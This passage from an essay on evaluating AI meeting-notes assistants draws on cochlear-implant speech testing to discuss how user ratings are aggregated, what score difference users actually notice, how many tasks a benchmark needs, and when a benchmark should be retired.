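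Averaging over users removes most of the differences between people. Suppose the notes assistants' true quality varies with a standard deviation of 5 points on a user rating scale, while individual users of any one assistant vary by 15 points around its average. A benchmark that measured quality perfectly would have a correlation with individual ratings of

5 ÷ √(5² + 15²) ≈ 0.32

so it would explain only 10% of the variation. If the company averaged the ratings of 100 users for each assistant, the spread due to individuals would shrink from 15 points to 1.5, and the correlation with the averages would be

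5 ÷ √(5² + 1.5²) ≈ 0.96

The same benchmark would then explain 92% of the variation. It would be an excellent guide to which assistant to buy, even though it would poorly predict how happy one employee will be. So a weak correlation among patients doesn't show that speech tests were bad at comparing devices. AI developers should expect higher correlations than implant researchers found, and a system-level correlation of 0.24 would be a bad sign.

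Benchmarks agree quite closely with one another when researchers compare systems. *TRUEBench* (2025) tested how well 31 models follow the many constraints of office work. Scores on MMLU-Pro, an older benchmark of academic knowledge, explained 83% of the variation in the results, and scores on GPQA Diamond explained 73%. Some models still ranked very differently, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was 16th and 19th on the older tests and ninth on TRUEBench. This comparison covers only how well one benchmark predicts another, and none of the three measured whether anyone found a model useful.

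OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) made a rare comparison between a benchmark and actual use. It compared how much GPT-5.6 had improved on GDPval for each business department's work with how quickly that department increased the share of its requests going to OpenAI's most advanced models. The share tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation as 0.34 across 19 departments, which means the GDPval gains explain about 12% of the variation in growth.

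With 19 departments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the true correlation could be zero or quite strong. The correlation is across departments, so it can't show whether GDPval ranks different companies' models as users would. Use is also an imperfect measure of benefit, since a department might send more requests because a manager encouraged it. OpenAI's researchers conclude only that benchmarks may help to forecast use but leave out much of what drives it.

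The system with the best average score can also be a bad choice for some people. If the assistants make more mistakes with some accents, a company-wide score could be excellent while the notes are useless to one team. Mondal and Bhardwaj want results for each combination of user, goal and setting. That would require a lot of data, but a company could at least report separately on the groups that its interviews suggested might do badly.

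### Set the smallest difference users notice

Developers often announce benchmark gains of a point or two, which users may not notice. Medicine has a concept for this, the minimal clinically important difference. *Establishing the minimal clinically important difference (MCID)*, a study of a questionnaire for middle-ear disease, defines it in the usual way, as the smallest difference in score that patients perceive as beneficial and that would justify changing their treatment, if side effects and cost allow.

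The smallest change that matters to a patient is different from the smallest change a test can detect. A patient's score can rise by more than measurement error without the patient noticing much, and a change that matters to the patient can be too small for the questionnaire to detect. For cochlear implants, nobody had calculated even the smallest detectable change until McRackan and colleagues did for CIQOL in 2023.

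The company could find the smallest score difference that staff notice by showing them two sets of notes from the same meeting, without naming the assistants, and asking whether one is better. Suppose most people see no difference until the assistants' battery scores are about 6 points apart. B and C, which are 2 points apart, would then count as tied, and the company could choose between them on price or on whichever domain matters more to it. B's 8-point lead over A would count as a real advantage.

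The battery needs enough tasks to detect a 6-point gap. For two assistants that each pass about 60% of n separate tasks, the gap has to exceed

1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ n)

before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Setting this equal to 0.06 gives about 510 tasks. AI has an advantage here, because a model can do 510 tasks without getting tired, while an implant user would have to sit through more than ten CNC lists for each device.

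The company would have to repeat the exercise from time to time, because people's standards change. *Response shift in hearing related quality of life after cochlear implantation* studied this in implant users with a "then-test", in which patients rate their earlier condition again after treatment. This shows how far their idea of good hearing has moved, but it depends on memory, since they can't hear again as they did before surgery. A company can avoid this problem by keeping last year's notes and asking staff to judge them beside this year's.

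A measure based on differences users notice also misses harms they don't see. If an assistant invents one commitment in every thousand meetings, hardly anyone will notice, but the person affected could miss a deadline or lose a client. The company needs a fixed limit on such failures, whatever users say in the comparison.

### Decide in advance when to retire the test

The profession dropped HINT long ago, but the US disability rule still depends on it. A benchmark's designers can avoid this problem by agreeing, before the first results, on how they will replace the benchmark. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) recommends such a plan and lists seven reasons for retiring a test, including scores near the maximum, leaked answers, tasks that nobody needs any more, and a high rate of errors in the answer key. It cites a study that found errors in 57% of the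 MMLU virology questions it analysed.

San Joaquin and colleagues set no thresholds because they think judgement should develop case by case. That is reasonable for a whole field, but a single benchmark needs numerical thresholds, or its owners can always find a reason to keep it for another year. The company could agree to replace the tasks if the best assistant comes within 6 points of the maximum, since users couldn't notice any further improvement. This rule would have triggered the replacement of HINT but not of SWE-bench Verified, which became unreliable while its best score was still well below the maximum.

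So each year the company should write some new tasks and compare scores on the old and new ones. If an assistant does much better on the old tasks, its developer has probably seen them. The company should also repeat the comparison with real use. If the correlation across ten or more assistants falls below an agreed level, such as 0.5, the battery no longer measures what staff care about, even if no assistant is near the maximum score.

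Popularity is a poor reason to keep a test. Wide use makes results easier to compare, but a widely used test can still be a poor one, as HINT was. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) rates benchmarks partly on how well they separate models and partly on how widely people use them. SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, scored 0.998 out of 1 for separating models but had only three recorded uses. It ranked below Humanity's Last Exam, which scored 0.661 but had 56 recorded uses.

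San Joaquin and colleagues point out that AI companies have little reason to retire a benchmark on which their models look good, and that researchers may defend a test they built. They would therefore also let outside bodies, such as governments or industry panels, retire a benchmark, and its developers could appeal. They also recommend a visible version number, so that nobody compares scores from different versions by mistake.

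When the company introduces a new version of the battery, it should run the old and new versions on the same assistants for a while. The lack of this overlap was one reason the National Academies could not convert other tests' scores into HINT scores. With AI the overlap is easy to arrange, as long as the older systems are still available. The company's contracts with suppliers should refer to the current version of the battery instead of naming a particular test, so that the company doesn't choose an assistant based on an outdated test.
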